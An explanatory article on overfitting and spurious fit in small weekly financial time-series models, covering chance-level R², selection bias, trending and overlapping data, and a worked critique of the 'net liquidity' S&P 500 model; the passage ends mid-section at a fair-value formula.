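# Overfitting and inflated in-sample accuracy in small financial time-series models: how to recognise and test for it

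## Why a close fit is easy to get with weekly market data

A financial time-series model is a rule that uses information available today to forecast a market's next move. Analysts usually build one by picking some predictors (interest rates, trading volume, last week's price change), fitting the rule to past data and checking how closely its forecasts match that same data. Overfitting means fitting accidental features of that period, which makes the model less accurate on new data. It happens very easily with one to three years of weekly market data, because the sample is small and almost all of the movement is unpredictable.

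### Returns, fits and scores

The weekly return is the percentage change in price from one week's close to the next. A regression forecasts it as a constant plus a weighted sum of the predictors. With a single predictor, the fitted equation might be 0.1% + 0.5 × last week's return, which gives a forecast of +0.6% after a week of +1%. The standard fitting method, ordinary least squares, chooses the constant and weights (together, the coefficients) that minimise the sum of squared errors over the sample.

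R² is the share of the variation in the target that the model accounts for. If the squared deviations of the returns from their average sum to 400 and the model's squared errors sum to 380, R² is 1 − 380/400, or 5%. R² can be measured in-sample, on the data the analyst used to choose or fit the model, or out-of-sample, on data that played no part in either. Adding a predictor never lowers in-sample R², because least squares can give it a weight of zero. For out-of-sample data, Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define R² as one minus the model's squared forecast error divided by that of a simple benchmark, the average return up to the forecast date. This R² is negative when the model forecasts worse than the benchmark. For example, it is −5% if the model's squared errors sum to 210 over a year and the benchmark's sum to 200.

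The hit rate is the share of periods in which a model correctly predicts the market's direction. In *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R² and Directional Accuracy*, Zhang (2026) relates it to R² for a forecaster who is right with probability p, assuming that being right is independent of the size of the move. The best forecast is then the typical move multiplied by 2p − 1, and out-of-sample R² is κ(2p − 1)², where κ depends on the shape of the return distribution. Zhang estimated κ at 0.55 for daily S&P 500 returns, so a hit rate of 55% corresponds to an R² of only 0.55 × 0.10², or about 0.5%. A tiny R² on new data therefore does not rule out some skill at predicting direction. The formula doesn't work for in-sample figures, though, because least squares gives the most weight to the largest moves, which breaks the independence assumption.

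People who trade on forecasts tend to look at a backtest, a simulation of a trading rule on past data. The main figure is usually the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of returns. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of periods in a year gives the annual ratio (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014, *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*). A rule that earns 0.1% a week above cash with a standard deviation of 2% has a weekly ratio of 0.05 and an annual one of about 0.36. The US stock market had about the same ratio without any forecasting; Campbell and Thompson put its annual ratio at 0.374 in data going back to 1871.

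These scores mean little unless they are compared with the score of a null model, which is a model with no true forecasting ability. For direction, the simplest null model is a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that the null model does at least as well as the real one did. A coin gets eight or more weeks right out of ten about 5.5% of the time, so eight out of ten has a p-value of 0.055. That is just above the usual thresholds, which the textbook chapter *The Dangers of Backtesting* gives as 0.01 to 0.05. This calculation assumes a single attempt. If someone makes many attempts and reports only the best one, the same p-value is much weaker evidence of forecasting ability.

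### How little three years of prices contain

Three years of weekly data give 156 observations. Kelly and Xiu (2023), in *Financial Machine Learning*, contrast this "small data" setting with other uses of machine learning, where researchers can often collect or generate as many examples as they want. New market data arrive only as time passes.

The observations are also very noisy. *Quantile Predictions for Equity Premium using Penalized Quantile Regression* (2025) reports a mean of 0.7% and a standard deviation of 5.4% for 1,141 months of S&P 500 returns above the risk-free rate, from December 1926 to December 2021. If weekly returns are treated as independent, these figures convert to a weekly mean of about 0.16% and a standard deviation of about 2.6%, so an ordinary week's swing is about sixteen times the average gain. Over 156 weeks, the standard error of the mean (the typical error in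 estimating it) is 2.6/√156, or 0.21%, which is larger than the mean. It would take around twenty years of data before the average return was two standard errors above zero. That is the data needed to estimate one number, and a regression with eight predictors has nine to estimate.

Stock returns appear to be only slightly predictable out of sample. In Campbell and Thompson's tests on monthly returns, a smoothed earnings-price ratio reached an out-of-sample R² of 0.43%, which they consider economically valuable. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov examined dozens of published predictors in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*. In the first 32 rows of their results, nearly all of them monthly, only six out-of-sample figures are positive, and the best is 0.74%. For individual stocks, Kelly and Xiu cite an R² of about 1% a month from a regression with 15 variables,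 and −35% from one with roughly 1,000 predictors, each with some record of success in earlier research.

There is less evidence for weekly data. The investment-research site CXO Advisory compared weekly changes in a published leading index with the S&P 500's return in the following week and got an R² of 0.000. Campbell and Thompson argue that the plausible R² is smaller at shorter forecast horizons, in proportion to the squared Sharpe ratio. On that scaling, a monthly R² of 0.43% becomes a weekly R² of about 0.1%, which is a correlation of roughly 0.03 between forecast and outcome. Since the standard error of a correlation is close to 1/√n, it would take about 4,000 weeks, or 77 years, for a true correlation of that size to be two standard errors from zero. A strong weekly relation found in three years of data therefore very probably doesn't reflect real predictive power.

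In a small sample, a couple of observations can also account for most of the fit. CXO Advisory checked a forecasting service's weekly S&P 500 predictions over 104 weeks and found an R² of 5%. When it removed two weeks, one with a loss of 18.1% and one with a gain of 11.9%, the R² dropped to 2%.

### How noise gets into the fit

Every return has a part that someone with perfect knowledge of the market's regularities could have predicted, and a surprise. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, use this to take forecasts apart. An ordinary regression forecast is a weighted sum of past returns, so it splits the same way:

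forecast = (weights × past predictable parts) + (weights × past surprises)

The first term is signal and the second is noise. The noise term resembles the surprises in the sample because they produced it, so it raises in-sample accuracy. It is unrelated to new surprises, so it adds error to out-of-sample predictions.

Suppose that in some week the predictable part of the return was +0.1% and the surprise +2.4%, for a total of +2.5%. One predictor happened to be unusually high that week, and because of this coincidence the regression gives a fitted value of +0.6%. The in-sample error shrinks from 2.4 to 1.9 points because the model has fitted half a point of the surprise. The next time the predictor is that high, the forecast will be +0.6% again, although the predictable part is still +0.1%. A positive surprise can make that forecast more accurate, but surprises average out to zero, so over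 many such weeks the extra half point adds its square, 0.25, to the mean squared error.

The noise term grows with the number of coefficients per observation, and one can calculate how much in-sample fit it yields by luck. Choosing among models also inflates the fit. An analyst who tries several versions of a model and keeps the best will tend to keep one that happens to match the noise in the sample, even if each version is simple. Bailey and colleagues show that the best of just ten trading rules with no merit, judged on one year of data, has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57, about four times that of the stock market.

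Chen and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same split. If noise in the forecast always adds error, then measured out-of-sample R² understates how predictable returns are. By their estimate, at least 20% of the variation in US market returns is predictable in principle, even though the models in their own tests had negative out-of-sample R². This estimate deserves some caution because it treats the surprises as independent draws from one distribution, whereas market volatility comes in clusters. Even if the 20% is right, it describes what someone who already knew the true relation could achieve. An analyst with 104 weeks of data has to learn the relation from those weeks, so the estimate is no reason to believe a particular fitted model.

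### Four reasons accuracy fails to last

When a model fits two years of data well and then performs badly, overfitting is the first explanation to consider. There are three other possible causes, and a test that detects one may miss another.

The pattern an overfitted model finds was never real, so its accuracy drops as soon as the data are new. Testing the model on later data and comparing it with null models are therefore the right ways to detect overfitting.

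Leakage is the use, in fitting or forecasting, of information not available at the forecast date. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, thinks that blatant cases are rare in mature work but subtle ones are widespread. An analyst may rescale a predictor with an average from the whole sample, including weeks that had not happened yet, or test only on companies that survived to the end of the sample. Leakage can pass a test on later data if the same mistake affects those weeks too, and accuracy then collapses only when somebody trades with real money. The remedy is to inspect the dates and construction of every series, because the scores will look fine. Nikolopoulos adds that leakage and searching over many versions of a model make each other worse, because the search will tend to select whichever version exploits the leak.

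In the other two explanations, the pattern was real. One is that markets change. Kelly and Xiu point to regulation and technology, and a relation that held under one set of conditions may stop holding when those conditions change. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025), one adaptive method had an out-of-sample R² of 4.1% on industry portfolios over the full test period, which is high for this literature, but −1.9% between June and October 1990 and 11.5% in the 2001 recession. Five months is a very short window, and some of that spread must be luck. Still, a single average over a test period can hide the fact that a model works only in certain conditions, so it helps to break results down by date and refit the model over time.

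A pattern can also disappear because traders compete it away. If a predictor shows that stocks will beat bonds next month, investors who notice will buy stocks now, which raises the price immediately and removes next month's gain. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* describes this mechanism, and *Elusive Return Predictability* reports results that would fit it, with forecasting models for US stocks performing poorly most of the time and having modest success for short periods. Accuracy that fades once a method becomes widely known suggests competition, while a break that coincides with a new policy or a crisis suggests a changed market. A year of weekly results is probably too little to tell the two apart.

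### One analyst, 104 weeks

In a hypothetical example, an analyst has 104 weekly returns on a stock index and eight predictors, fits 40 versions of a regression, and keeps the best. Its in-sample R² is 0.15, and it predicts the direction correctly in 64 of the 104 weeks, a hit rate of 61.5%. Over the following 52 weeks, it is correct in 29, or 55.8%.

An R² of 0.15 would be extraordinary if it were real. By Campbell and Thompson's formula, a predictive regression raises the average return above cash, for an investor who can borrow freely, by a proportion of R²/(1 − R²) × (1 + S²)/S², where S is the market's Sharpe ratio over the same period. For their monthly R² of 0.43%, the gain is about 36%. For a weekly R² of 0.15, with S² at about 0.0027, the return rises more than sixtyfold. Campbell and Thompson describe regressions with large R² values as "too profitable to believe", and 0.15 is large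 enough to fit that description. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not identify the fault or rule out some small real predictive ability. The later hit rate of 55.8% does not help at first glance either, since it falls within the 55% to 60% that Zhang gives as typical of financial forecasting.

It makes sense to start with the tests that take little work and no new data. The analyst can first calculate how high an R² eight useless predictors would reach in 104 weeks, then check the data for trends or overlapping periods that create a fit by themselves, and for information from the future. A block of data can serve as an untouched test only once, so the analyst saves the 52 later weeks until the model has passed these checks. The hold-out test (a single final trial on later data) and the walk-forward test (repeated refitting on past data to forecast the next period) come next.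 The analyst then has to compare 29 out of 52 with chance and correct for the 39 rejected versions. The last and most laborious check is to repeat the whole search, with all 40 versions, on resampled and artificial data that contain no real relationship to find.

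## Work out how well a useless model would fit

The first check needs only the number of predictors, k, and the number of observations, n. If none of the predictors is related to the returns, ordinary least squares still gives an average in-sample R² of k/(n − 1). With 8 predictors and 104 weeks, that is 8/103, or 0.078, so chance alone would produce about half of the analyst's R² of 0.15.

### Why noise has an R²

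Subtracting the average from each of the n weekly returns leaves deviations that sum to zero, so only n − 1 of them are free to vary. Together they form a vector in n − 1 dimensions, and the k predictors span k of those dimensions. Least squares finds the part of the vector that lies within those k dimensions, and R² is that part's share of the vector's squared length. If the predictors are irrelevant, the vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Each dimension then accounts for 1/(n − 1) of the squared length on average, so the average R² is k/(n − 1).

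The R² of a useless regression varies around that average from sample to sample. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, proves that it follows a Beta distribution (a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters k/2 and (n − k − 1)/2, which are 4 and 47.5 for the analyst. The standard deviation is 0.037, and one useless regression in twenty has an R² above 0.146. The table gives the average R² for other sizes, with the level that one in twenty exceeds in brackets.

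| Predictors | 52 weeks | 104 weeks | 156 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 (0.115) | 0.019 (0.058) | 0.013 (0.038) |
| 4 | 0.078 (0.179) | 0.039 (0.091) | 0.026 (0.061) |
| 8 | 0.157 (0.287) | 0.078 (0.146) | 0.052 (0.098) |
| 16 | 0.314 (0.470) | 0.155 (0.245) | 0.103 (0.165) |

The Beta distribution applies only if the weekly surprises are independent and normally distributed with constant volatility, and if nobody chose the predictors by looking at the returns. Real weekly returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, and their volatility clusters. Fat tails don't change the average R² of k/(n − 1), which holds whenever every ordering of the returns is equally likely. The one-in-twenty levels are less reliable. If a predictor takes its extreme values in the same turbulent weeks as the market, those few weeks dominate the fit and high values of R² become more common.

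To test an R² against this distribution, one converts it into an F-statistic:

F = (n − k − 1)/k × R²/(1 − R²)

The analyst's F-statistic is 95/8 × 0.15/0.85, or 2.1, with a p-value of 0.044. About one useless regression in 23 would fit at least this well. The result would just pass the 5% threshold if the analyst had run only one regression, but it was the best of 40.

Luck also raises the in-sample hit rate, because each week's return helped to determine the coefficients and so pulled that week's fitted value towards it. With normally distributed noise, a useless regression of this size gets the direction right in about 59% of the weeks used to fit it, which is 61 or 62 out of 104. A coin is therefore the wrong null model for the analyst's in-sample 64, and comparing it with the 52 expected from a coin gives a misleadingly low p-value of about 0.012.

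### The mirror image on new data

Fitting noise raises in-sample accuracy and lowers accuracy on new data by about the same amount. Suppose a regression has k predictors and n observations, and the surprises have variance σ². Ding shows that the noise in the fitted values then has an average variance of σ²(k + 1)/n, where the extra 1 is for the constant. This noise lowers the average squared error in the sample from σ² to σ²(1 − (k + 1)/n) and raises it on new data to σ²(1 + (k + 1)/n).

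The benchmark, the historical average return, is also an estimate, with one coefficient, so its squared error on new data is σ²(1 + 1/n). The analyst's model has an error 113/105 times as large, which makes its expected out-of-sample R² −0.076, or roughly −k/n. This calculation reuses the old predictor values. In a real new week the predictors also take new values, and Ding's formula for the error on an observation left out of the fit gives about −0.084. A useless model of this size should therefore produce an out-of-sample R² of around −8%, and such a result doesn't mean that betting against the model would make money.

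Estimation error causes the same loss of out-of-sample accuracy in a model with some real predictive power. Suppose the eight predictors truly account for 7.8% of the variation in returns, the figure adjusted R² (explained below) gives for the analyst's model. Someone who knew the true coefficients would get an out-of-sample R² of 0.078. The analyst has to estimate them from 104 weeks of data, and the errors in those estimates lower the expected out-of-sample R² by about 0.078, to close to zero.

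### What adjusted R², AIC and BIC correct

Adjusted R² takes away the fit that useless predictors would provide on average:

adjusted R² = 1 − (n − 1)/(n − k − 1) × (1 − R²)

Adjusted R² is zero when R² is exactly k/(n − 1). The analyst's R² of 0.15 becomes 0.078 after adjustment, which equals the chance level only by coincidence. Adjusted R² estimates how much of the variance the true relation explains, so it leaves out the error added by estimating the coefficients.

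Akaike's information criterion (AIC) penalises each coefficient a model estimates. It is n × ln(RSS/n) + 2(k + 1), where n is the number of observations, k is the number of predictors and RSS is the sum of squared errors. A lower value is better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the 2 with ln(n), which is 4.6 for 104 weeks, so it favours smaller models. For the analyst's data, AIC is 0.9 lower with the eight predictors than without them, which is close to a tie and consistent with an expected out-of-sample R² near zero. AICc, a version of AIC for small samples, is 1.3 higher with the predictors. BIC is 20 higher with them, which is clear evidence against the model.

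Statisticians disagree about whether to use AIC or BIC. Ding cites theoretical results that BIC finds the true model in large samples if that model is linear and among the candidates, whereas AIC gives better forecasts if no candidate is exactly right. Ding recommends AIC because the assumption of a true linear model is rarely justified. David Freedman, a statistician and persistent critic of regression modelling, objects in *Limits of Econometrics* that AIC works only as the sample size goes to infinity, and that it overfits even then.

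The more serious problem is that all of these formulas account only for the predictors in the final model, not for those the analyst tried and dropped. With 104 weeks of data, adding one useless predictor to an empty model raises adjusted R² about 32% of the time, improves AIC about 16% of the time and improves BIC about 3% of the time. These are reasonable error rates for a single attempt. But if an analyst tries 40 useless predictors that are unrelated to each other, the chance that at least one improves BIC is about three in four. Bailey and colleagues likewise criticise AIC for not accounting for trials that the researcher doesn't mention.

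### Choosing predictors after looking

In a 1983 paper, *A Note on Screening Regression Equations*, Freedman showed how much damage this does. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers, called one column the target and regressed it on the other 50. Then, as many researchers do with real data, he kept only the predictors with p-values below 0.25 and fitted a second regression to the same 100 rows.

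Freedman repeated this ten times, but Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, ran it 1,000 times. The first regression had an average R² of 0.50, as the formula predicts (50/99). Its average F was 1.05 and its average p-value 0.50, so an F-test would have misled nobody. After screening, the average R² fell to 0.31, but the average F rose to 3.28 and the average p-value dropped to 0.011. Ding's rerun gave a higher R² after screening, about 0.37.

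The F-test is invalid here because its null distribution is calculated as if the surviving predictors were the only ones tried. About 12 of the 50 should survive the screen by chance. A regression on 12 useless predictors chosen in advance would have an average R² of 0.12, but these 12 reach 0.31 because they were selected for matching the noise. Adjusted R² does little to correct this, and is still about 0.21 when no predictor has any real relationship with the outcome. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, ran simulations in which some of the candidate predictors were genuine. They also found that adjusted R² was highly inflated after selection, and that in most samples a large share of the selected variables was noise.

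More careful selection methods don't remove the problem. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, generated samples of 40 observations with 20 useless predictors and used stepwise selection, which adds and removes predictors one at a time according to their p-values. The 95% confidence intervals for the predictors it kept contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. They report that picking the single best model by AIC or AICc gives similar results. Selection also exaggerated the effect of a real but weak predictor. Its true coefficient was 0.05, but its estimate averaged 0.168 when it was selected, because a weak effect passes the test only when the sample overstates it. They recommend averaging over many models instead of choosing one, which brought the intervals' coverage back to about 95%.

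The best-known financial example, *Stupid Data Miner Tricks* (Leinweber, 1995), began as a joke. Leinweber searched a United Nations database covering 140 countries for series that matched the annual closing level of the S&P 500 from 1983 to 1993. Butter production in Bangladesh alone gave an R² of 0.75. Adding butter and cheese production in the United States raised it to 0.95, and adding the sheep populations of both countries raised it to 0.99.

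If each of the five series had its own coefficient, useless predictors would reach an average R² of 5/10 with 11 annual observations, even without any search. The butter result alone is harder to get by luck. A single random series would reach an R² of 0.75 in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, but a database of that size allows a great many attempts. Leinweber also made a match easier to find by fitting the level of the index, which rose over the period, so any other rising series would match it to some extent. Leinweber points out that a model using interest rates and GDP might have equally good statistics and make no more sense, but would sound far more plausible.

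Leinweber then fit the index perfectly using only the year as input. He used a ninth-degree polynomial, which has ten coefficients, enough to pass through all ten closes from 1983 to 1992. It forecast −64,311 for the end of 1993, when he gives the actual figure as 445.

### Counting parameters in flexible models

In an ordinary regression, k is easy to count. But many forecasting methods restrain their coefficients or adjust other settings, so the number of coefficients is a poor guide to how closely they can follow noise. A better measure is how much a week's fitted value would change if that week's return were one point higher. Ding calls this the observation's leverage and shows that in ordinary regression the leverages add up to the number of coefficients. For other methods, the same sum gives the effective degrees of freedom, which need not be a whole number.

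Ridge regression is a simple case. It minimises the squared errors plus a penalty, λ, times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Suppose the analyst's eight predictors are uncorrelated, each with a mean square of 1, and λ is 104. Every coefficient is then half its size in ordinary regression, and the eight count as four effective parameters. If the predictors are useless, the expected R² is 0.058 in-sample and about −0.019 out-of-sample. That gap is half as wide as the one for ordinary regression with the same number of predictors.

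Lags, thresholds and averaging windows also count as parameters when someone tunes them on the same data, even though they rarely appear in a table of coefficients. Suppose an analyst tries one useless predictor at ten different lags and keeps the one that fits best. If the lagged versions are nearly uncorrelated, the best one has an average R² of about 3.8/103, so the single coefficient in the final table fits as much noise as 3.8 ordinary ones. The extra fit is smaller for a slow-moving predictor such as an interest rate, because its values at neighbouring lags are almost the same.

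A trading rule with very few settings can still overfit badly. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) describes a rule with four: the day of the month to enter the market, how long to hold, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The paper's standard limits on these settings allow 55,000 combinations. Over 400 runs on random prices, the best combination had an in-sample Sharpe ratio of around 0.9 but averaged about zero on new random prices.

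For complicated procedures no formula may exist, but one can run the entire procedure, tuning included, on random returns and multiply the average R² by n − 1. The result is the number of ordinary useless predictors that would fit equally well. (Models with more parameters than observations need separate treatment, because they can fit any sample perfectly.)

### Warning signs in a published table

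Most regression tables give R², the number of predictors and the number of observations, which is enough to calculate F and the average R² that useless predictors would produce. For example, suppose a model with 12 predictors and 60 monthly observations has an R² of 0.22. Useless predictors would produce an average R² of 12/59, or 0.20, and F is 1.1, so the table contains practically no evidence of a relation. A reader can't judge the R² if the table omits the number of observations or predictors.

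A table in which every predictor is significant is also suspicious. Weak but genuine predictors should often miss the significance threshold in a sample this small, so the absence of insignificant predictors suggests that somebody removed them. The reader then needs to check the text for how many candidates there were at the start. *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression* (Freedman, Pee and Midthune, 1992; a different Freedman) puts the point at which stepwise selection becomes a practical concern at 0.25 candidates per observation. With 104 weeks that is 26 candidates, which an analyst can reach with seven series at four lags each.

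Looking at individual coefficients only if the overall F-test is significant, as statistics textbooks have long recommended, is a subtler form of selection. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (McGough, Witten and Kessler, 2025) shows that it makes the usual p-values for the coefficients invalid. With a single useless predictor, the F-test and the test of its coefficient are the same, so every reported result is a false positive. The standard corrections for testing several coefficients don't fix this, but the paper provides a method that does. A reader can apply it to a published regression using only its standard output.

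The reader should also question oddly specific settings, such as a seven-week lag for one predictor and an eleven-week lag for another, or a sample that starts in an unexplained month. Each may have a good reason, but settings without one probably came from a search for the best fit. Finally, the reader should check whether the target is a return or a price level. An R² of 0.9 is implausible for weekly returns, but predictors with no forecasting value can easily reach it on price levels.

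## Check whether trends or overlapping periods create the fit

The chance levels worked out so far assume that each week's value is independent of the others. Price levels break that assumption because this week's price is nearly the same as last week's. Returns measured over overlapping periods break it too because they share some of the same weeks. In both cases the data contain far fewer independent observations than rows, so a useless model can fit much better than those chance levels.

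### Why unrelated trends correlate

Suppose two series each rise by 1 point a week for 104 weeks, and each has its own random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The rise gives each series a variance of about 901, and the error adds 100. The correlation between them is therefore about 901/1,001, or 0.90, although neither influences the other. They are correlated because both are low at the start and high at the end, as is anything else that grew over those two years. The correlation between their weekly changes is zero, apart from sampling error.

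Two unrelated series can be strongly correlated even if neither has a steady trend. A random walk is a series whose next value equals its current value plus an unpredictable step, which describes a stock index fairly well over short periods. Random walks drift far from their starting point, and two of them will often drift together, or in opposite directions, for most of a sample. The correlation between two independent random walks averages zero, but it has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 however long the series are.

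Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often significance tests find a relation between unrelated random walks. They generated independent random walks of 50 observations, regressed one on another, and repeated this 100 times. A test at the 5% level should have found a relation in about 5 of the 100 regressions, but it did so in 76. With five unrelated random walks as predictors, the count rose to 96, and the average adjusted R² was 0.59. When they ran the regressions on changes instead, the rejection rates fell to between 2% and 10%, close to the expected 5%.

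A longer sample makes the problem worse. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, proved that the t-statistic in a regression between unrelated random walks tends to grow with the square root of the number of observations, so with enough data the test will almost always be significant.

### How repeating last week's price earns a high R²

An easy way to get a high R² on price levels is to forecast that next week's price will equal this week's. If the price follows a random walk, the error of this forecast is the weekly step. Over n weeks, the variance of the price around its sample mean is, on average, about n/6 times the variance of one step. The no-change forecast therefore has an R² of roughly 1 − 6/n, which is 0.94 for 104 weeks and 0.96 for 156.

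A regression or neural network that receives last week's price as an input will usually learn to repeat it with small adjustments. On a chart, the forecasts follow the market closely but one week late, so moving the forecast line back by a week places it almost exactly on the price line. Trading on these forecasts would earn nothing, because a forecast of no change gives no reason to buy or sell.

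Percentage accuracy is equally uninformative. If the S&P 500 is at 7,400 and its weekly returns have a standard deviation of 2.6%, the no-change forecast typically misses by about 190 points. A model that typically misses by 210 points is "97% accurate" but performs worse than the no-change forecast.

### Four checks, in order

**Refitting the model on weekly changes** tests whether shared trends created the fit. The analyst replaces each trending series with its weekly change (percentage change for prices) and reruns the regression. If the fit came from shared trends, R² will fall to about the level that useless predictors produce. A real effect that takes several weeks to appear may also look weak in weekly changes, so it is worth repeating the regression on four-week changes that don't overlap.

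Comparing a model's forecasts with a forecast of no change shows whether the model has only learned to repeat the last price. Out-of-sample R² makes this comparison if its benchmark is the last known price instead of the historical average price. The test should use weeks later than those used for fitting.

One check is to **inspect the residuals**, the model's errors in the sample. If a positive error usually follows a positive error, the model has missed something slow-moving and its p-values are wrong. With 104 weeks of data, a correlation between successive residuals outside about ±0.2 is a warning. Regression software often prints the Durbin-Watson statistic, d, which is roughly 2 × (1 − that correlation), so a d well below 2 is also a warning. Granger and Newbold's single-predictor regressions on levels had an average d of 0.32, or a correlation of 0.84.

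A common rule of thumb is to treat a regression as spurious if R² is greater than d. The rule misses many cases. In those regressions, the average adjusted R² was 0.26, below the average d. Residual tests also miss a model that repeats last week's price, because the weekly price changes it fails to predict are unrelated to each other. Detecting such a model requires checking whether it beats a no-change forecast.

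**Test for cointegration.** Two series can each drift anywhere while the gap between them stays small, as with the prices of two classes of shares in the same company. Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-integration and Error Correction*, call such series cointegrated. Their test regresses the level of one series on the level of the other, then regresses the weekly change in the residual on last week's residual. If the series are cointegrated, a large gap tends to shrink, so the coefficient in the second regression is negative. With two series and about 100 observations, its t-statistic must be below about −3.4 to reject no cointegration at the 5% level. The usual cutoff of −2 is too lenient because the first regression has already made the gap look as stable as possible.

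The test assumes that each series behaves like a random walk, that the relation between them stays the same throughout the sample, and that the second regression includes enough past changes to remove leftover autocorrelation. It also assumes that nobody chose the series, the lag or the start date by looking for a good match.

Two years of weekly data is a short sample for this test. If the gap keeps a share φ of its size from one week to the next, the t-statistic is around −√(n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)). For 104 weeks, it is about −3.4 when φ is 0.8, a rate at which the gap halves in about three weeks. The test will often miss a relation whose gap closes more slowly, so failing it is weak evidence against cointegration. Even if the series pass, a forecaster still needs evidence that the gap predicts the market's next return, because the gap may close through movements in the predictor alone.

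### Overlapping returns and slow-moving predictors

Switching from prices to returns removes the trend, but analysts often bring part of the problem back by forecasting returns over several weeks. The 13-week return starting this week and the one starting next week share 12 weeks. An analyst with 104 weekly returns can calculate 92 of these 13-week returns, but only eight that don't overlap.

How much the overlap matters depends on the predictor. For the correlation between a predictor and a target, the effective number of observations is approximately

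n_eff = n / (1 + 2 × Σ r_x(j) r_y(j))

Here r_x(j) is the correlation between the predictor and its own value j weeks earlier, r_y(j) is the same for the target, and the sum runs over j from 1 upwards. If either series has no autocorrelation, the sum is zero and every row counts as a full observation. Overlapping h-week returns have r_y(j) = 1 − j/h, up to j = h. For 13-week returns and a predictor that keeps 95% of its deviation from one week to the next, the denominator is 10.5, so the 92 rows are equivalent to about 9 independent observations. A single predictor unrelated to returns then has an average R² of around 0.1, about ten times what it would be with 92 independent observations.

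The same arithmetic explains why R² can rise with the length of the forecast period, a pattern that persuaded many researchers that markets are easier to forecast over long periods. Suppose a slow-moving predictor has, by luck, an R² of 1% on weekly returns. Because the predictor hardly changes from week to week, its 13-week forecast is nearly 13 times its weekly forecast, and the variance of the forecast is nearly 169 times as large. The variance of the return is only 13 times as large, so R² rises to nearly 13%, although the regression contains almost no new evidence.

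Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw show in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability* (2008) that the fit should be expected to improve at longer horizons even when no predictability exists. For a predictor as persistent as the dividend yield, they calculate that estimates from one-year returns have a 99% correlation with those from two-year returns and a 94% correlation with those from five-year returns. A table in which the fit improves at every longer horizon is therefore close to a repetition of one chance result.

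Statistical packages offer standard errors that allow for overlap, such as Newey and West's, but these are usually too small when the sample has only a handful of independent periods. A better solution, which Hodrick (1992) developed in *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns*, is to regress one-week returns on the predictor's average over the past h weeks. This tests for nearly the same relation without overlap in the target.

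Slow-moving predictors that contain the price can bias a regression even when the returns are weekly. The dividend yield is dividends divided by price, so it falls when the market rises. In a short sample, any slow-moving series seems to return to its average more reliably than it really does, because the average is calculated from the same sample. High yields therefore seem to be followed by falling yields, which largely means rising prices, so the regression finds that high yields predict gains. Stambaugh (1999) analyses this bias in *Predictive Regressions*. If the yield keeps a share ρ of its deviation from average each week, the estimate of ρ is too low by about (1 + 3ρ)/n, where n is the number of weeks. For a ρ of 0.98 and 104 weeks, that is 0.038. A 1% rise in price lowers the yield by about 1%, so the forecast coefficient is too high by nearly the same amount. A yield 10% above its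 average would appear to add 0.38% to the next week's return, more than twice the market's average weekly gain, even if it had no predictive power. Predictors whose unexpected changes are unrelated to the market's don't have this bias.

In *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2003) describe another way slow-moving series can create a spurious fit. Returns look almost random from week to week, but they may contain a small, slow-moving expected part, for example because investors demand more compensation in bad times. An unrelated slow-moving predictor can line up with that hidden part for years, just as two random walks can line up with each other. They also found that searching through many predictors makes this worse, because the search tends to pick the most persistent ones. In weekly data, this effect alone is probably minor. If the hidden part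 accounts for 0.1% of the variance of returns, and both it and the predictor have a ρ of 0.98, the formula reduces 104 observations to about 99 effective ones. Over months or years, the hidden part can be a much larger share of returns, which makes the reduction larger.

The analyst with eight predictors was forecasting one-week returns, so neither trending prices nor overlapping periods can explain the R² of 0.15. Any predictor that contains the index price still needs a correction for Stambaugh's bias. If the analyst had used four-week returns and slow-moving predictors, a model with eight useless predictors would have had an average R² of nearly 0.3, so 0.15 would have been lower than expected by chance.

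### The "net liquidity" model

In July 2022 Max Anderson published a model on Twitter that linked the S&P 500 to three published figures:

net liquidity = Federal Reserve assets − the Treasury's account at the Fed − reverse repo

Reverse repo here means cash that money-market funds and others lend to the Fed overnight. The evidence was about two years of weekly data, in which the index followed net liquidity with a two-week lag chosen to fit the data. The correlation was 0.95, and the model became known for "95% accuracy".

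That figure is a correlation between levels, not a hit rate, so it doesn't measure how often the model got the direction right. The two rising series described earlier have a correlation of 0.90 in levels, yet you can't use the direction of one to predict whether the other will beat its usual weekly rise. Even if the weekly changes themselves had a correlation of 0.95 and were normally distributed around zero, their directions would agree in about 90% of weeks.

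With one predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of about 0.95 gives an R² of 0.90. That leaves about 10% of the variance unexplained, but the typical error is the square root of that share, or about 31% of the index's standard deviation. From mid-2020 to mid-2022 that standard deviation was around 450 points, so the model's typical error would be about 140 points. An index near 4,000 ordinarily moves about 100 points in a week, so a forecast of no change for the following week would have been more accurate.

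The sample was also much smaller than it looked. If net liquidity and the index each keep 98% of their deviation from week to week, the formula for the effective number of observations gives about two for the 104 weeks. That is too few for the formula to be exact, but it is consistent with the chart, where both series, like a great many others, rose after the pandemic crash and fell in 2022.

#### What the formula gives now

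A later version turned net liquidity into a "fair value" for the S&P 500. The formula that circulated among users of the charting site TradingView, which may not match Anderson's own calculation exactly, is

fair value = net liquidity in $ billions / 1.1 − 1,625

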